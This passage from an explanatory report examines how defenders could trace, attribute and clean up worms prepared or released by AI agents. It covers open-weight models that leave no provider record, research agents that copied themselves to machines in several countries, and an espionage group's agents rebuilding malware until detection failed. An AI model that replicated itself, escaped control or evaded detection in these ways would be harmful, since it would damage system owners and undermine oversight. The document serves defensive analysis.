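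Investigators also benefit from careless attackers, such as the operator of exploit_agent, who left its server exposed. An Iranian group that Google calls MUDDYCOAST asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the group's encryption keys and the addresses of its control servers. According to iTnews, this let Google disrupt more of the group's campaign. We can infer little from these cases about how often investigators would catch a careful attacker.

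### When the agent runs an open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The model's developer then has no account to ban and no record of the requests. Guan and colleagues deliberately built the Toronto worm this way and argue that even perfect commercial safeguards could not stop it.

Only the planner needs hardware to run a model, and the Toronto model fitted on one GPU. An attacker who already owns a suitable machine leaves no purchase or rental record. A more capable model would need more hardware, and an attacker who steals that capacity leaves evidence with its owner. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intrusion in which an attacker used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers in a victim's cloud account, then tried to get more GPUs. Cloud account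 owners can set alerts for new machines of this kind.

Defenders may also see the agent when it accesses other people's systems. The Toronto worm contacted its other copies in unusual ways, added its own login keys to the machines it captured and tried the same passwords across the network. Guan's team did not design it to hide, so a criminal's agent could be harder to spot. A planner that tests only on its own machines would produce none of these signs. If it also uses its own hardware and an open-weight model, defenders may see nothing until the worm spreads.

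Finding the planner's machine might not be enough either. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that, in a test by Palisade Research, an agent using an open-weight model copied itself to computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Police would need to act in all four countries to remove every copy. The test computers had weak defences and the researchers told the agent which ones to attack, so the result probably overstates how well an agent could escape this way.

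### What a loud outbreak gives investigators

Most intruders try to avoid attention, and often succeed for a while. Kutscher reports that the median intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, and the median for espionage was 122 days. A fast worm gives up this secrecy. Security companies start collecting copies within minutes or hours, and owners of vulnerable machines have a strong reason to patch.

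The response to React2Shell, a flaw in web software, gives an idea of how fast owners can act. Attackers began exploiting the flaw within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security problems, counted 77,664 vulnerable addresses on 5 December and 28,964 two days later. React2Shell was not a worm, and some owners may have blocked the scanner or taken machines offline without patching them. If patching explains most of the drop, the number of vulnerable machines halved about every 34 hours, compared with roughly every 16 days for Code Red.

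A second worm released on 7 December using the same flaw would have had 37 per cent as many targets as one released on 5 December. With random scanning, it would have taken 2.7 times as long to double its infections. The attacker therefore has a strong reason to use a different flaw for a second wave.

Investigators can learn how a scripted worm behaves from one captured copy. Records from thousands of infected machines can help them find where it came from, since each machine may have logged when the infection arrived and from which machine. Investigators can combine these records into a tree and follow it back towards the first machine.

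Accurate timing matters most at the start. At Slammer's growth rate, the first ten infections take about 28 seconds, so logs with timestamps only to the minute cannot show their order. A network telescope covering one in every 256 internet addresses could record a new copy almost immediately, because each Slammer copy sent about 4,000 probes a second and about 16 of those would reach the telescope.

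Evidence from outside the infected machines, such as records kept by telescopes and network providers, is also safer from tampering because the worm can't reach it. The Toronto worm could change its own code after capturing a machine, so Guan's team did not trust its logs and checked each machine independently. The worm in the combined design can't rewrite itself, but anything with administrator access can alter the records on a machine.

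The records of a worm's preparation are the oldest, so they are deleted first. NotPetya's planners had hidden access for 74 days before they released the worm. A company that deleted its logs after the usual 90 days would have had 16 days after the outbreak to save the earliest evidence. An agent that prepared a worm in two days would leave less evidence, but nearly all of it would be recent when the outbreak began.

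### Tracing the worm to its author

The first machine in the tree may belong to the attacker. If it was rented or hijacked instead, investigators need the provider's records of who paid for it or logged in. Kumar and colleagues found the machine that launched Witty, but nobody has publicly named the person who used it.

A worm's code can suggest that AI helped write it. Google had high confidence that AI had helped with the exploit in the planned mass attack, because the script had long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Google did not believe that its own model had been used, and it did not name another. As with the first Shai-Hulud worm, such traits don't show whether a person or an agent released the code.

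The agent's own records would be much better evidence. If the agent used a commercial model, the developer could search any requests it had kept for distinctive pieces of the captured worm. A match would identify the account and the time, and perhaps the agent's stated reasons for releasing the worm. Anthropic searched about 481 million records after its own accidents, so a large search is feasible. But if the attacker used a stolen key, the account would lead to another victim. If the agent used an open-weight model, the only record might be on the attacker's disk.

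AI also makes an attacker's skill a weaker clue to who they are. In 2004 Weaver and Ellis could treat Witty's quality as evidence about its author, because few people could write such a worm. Anthropic's investigators say that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Their cases include a lone activist and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns that would once have needed a team.

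The choice of victims is more revealing, since people still chose most of the targets in the cases Anthropic studied. NotPetya's entry through Ukrainian accounting software would suggest the same likely motive even if an agent had written all its code. The choice of victims is a weaker clue when a worm attacks random addresses.

### Watching or cutting the update channel

Besides watching or blocking an update channel, defenders can sometimes take it over, usually by redirecting infected machines to a server they control, called a sinkhole.

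The 2021 operation against Emotet, a Windows botnet that spread mainly through malicious email, used the channel in several of these ways. In January, police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers, so infected machines began contacting the police. According to the US Department of Justice, Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers since April 2020. German police then used the channel to send those machines a program that removed Emotet on 25 April. The operation worked, but criminals rebuilt the botnet in November using machines infected with other malware.

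An agent might shorten those ten months, since it is good at writing new malware. But it would still need a new way into machines, and police can arrest the people behind it.

Some attackers plan for losing a server. PROMPTSPY, Android malware that consults a Gemini model, lets its operators remotely change its control server, relay server and model access keys. Google responded by disabling the attacker's assets, and in May 2026 it reported finding no apps with the malware in its official store. The operators of the Tensorlake worm could change their server's address through a blockchain. Defenders have to block every route the attacker can use to update the malware at about the same time, because any that remain can be used to send out a new address.

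Watching the channel for longer gives investigators more information, but it also gives an agent time to prepare a second wave. An agent as fast as the PaperCut attackers could have a new exploit in about four hours. Investigators who can identify most infected machines within an hour or two would gain little by waiting longer, unless they are close to finding the operator.

Cutting the channel stops the attacker from changing the released copies, but it doesn't stop them from spreading.

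Defenders also can't expect the next worm to look like the last. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. Copies already released in a fast wave would stay detectable, but signatures made from them might not catch a worm built later.

### Cleaning up

The safest way to clean an infected machine is to disconnect it, rebuild it from a trusted copy and patch it before reconnecting. A restart removed Slammer, but at the peak of the outbreak an unpatched machine received an infectious probe about once every 78 seconds, so many would have been reinfected before their owners finished downloading the patch.

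Owners also have to change any logins the worm could have stolen, and they can't assume that their backups are clean. The French-speaking activist had altered one victim's backups, so restoring them would have brought the intrusion back. Kutscher reports that malware on some network appliances often survives a restart and normal repairs, and that these devices store too little data for a full investigation.

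Cleaning part of a network may fail if the rest reinfects it. Suppose each infected laptop infects 0.6 other laptops and 0.5 servers on average, and each infected server infects 0.6 other servers and 0.5 laptops. The worm would die out in either group alone, because each infection would cause fewer than one more. When the groups are connected, each infection causes 1.1 others, so the outbreak keeps growing. Blocking nine tenths of the traffic between the groups would cut that number to 0.65, and the worm would die out.

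*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) calculates a similar case for malicious instructions that spread between AI agents. With its hypothetical numbers, the combined figure is 1.092 without controls. Isolating the agents from outside systems and limiting what they store reduces it to 0.381. The same arithmetic applies to a worm that moves between two kinds of machine.

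Even a good clean-up leaves some machines infected for years. Suppose a worm infects 75,000 machines. Attentive owners have 90 per cent of them, and the number of those still infected halves every week. The other 10 per cent belong to people who do nothing, so the number of those still infected halves only every two years, as machines wear out. After a year about 5,300 machines are still infected, almost all in the neglected group, and after five years about 1,300 are.

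Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in 2008, followed a similar pattern on a larger scale. Security companies and other organisations blocked its update channel in 2009, and its makers later abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after the channel was blocked. National centres for helping people clean their computers had no visible effect on the rate of clean-up. The paper concluded that ordinary clean-up efforts didn't reach most of the remaining owners, and that some internet providers may not have thought an abandoned botnet was worth the trouble.

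Household cameras and routers could be worse, because their owners rarely look at them and some never receive updates. Internet providers can see their traffic and could contact the owners or isolate the devices, but each provider has to decide whether that is worth the cost.

The table compares the traces. The times are based on the assumption that an agent needs one to four days to prepare a worm and about four hours to develop a new exploit.

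| Trace | Phase | Who can act | Time available | Effect of an agent's involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a commercial model | Preparation | The model's developer | One to four days | Strengthens it, since the developer may hold a record of the planning; an open-weight model leaves no such record |
| Stolen model accounts or computing power | Preparation | The account's owner, cloud companies, the model's developer | One to four days | Strengthens it if the agent uses a lot; one worm may cost too little to notice |
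| Scanning and early attacks on real systems | Preparation and choice of moment | Network operators, security companies, the software's maker | Hours to days; none if the planner tests privately | Can strengthen it, because current attack agents favour speed over stealth |
| Captured copies of the worm | First wave and after | Security companies, software makers, police | Minutes to hours for blocking; years for an investigation | Weakens skill and style as clues to the author; copies are as easy to analyse as before |
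| Order of infection | First wave and after | Telescope operators, network providers, police | Often about 90 days before owners delete logs | Little change, though the first machine may lead only to another victim |
| Update channel | Follow-up | Police, hosting companies, network providers | About four hours before a new exploit could be ready | Weakens it, because the attacker can use the channel and replace it sooner |
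| Stolen logins | Follow-up | Owners and the services that issued the logins | Hours, if an agent starts using them at once | Weakens the defence, because an agent can try many logins quickly |
| Leftover infections | Follow-up | Owners, internet providers | Months to years | Little change unless the attacker still has a channel to them |
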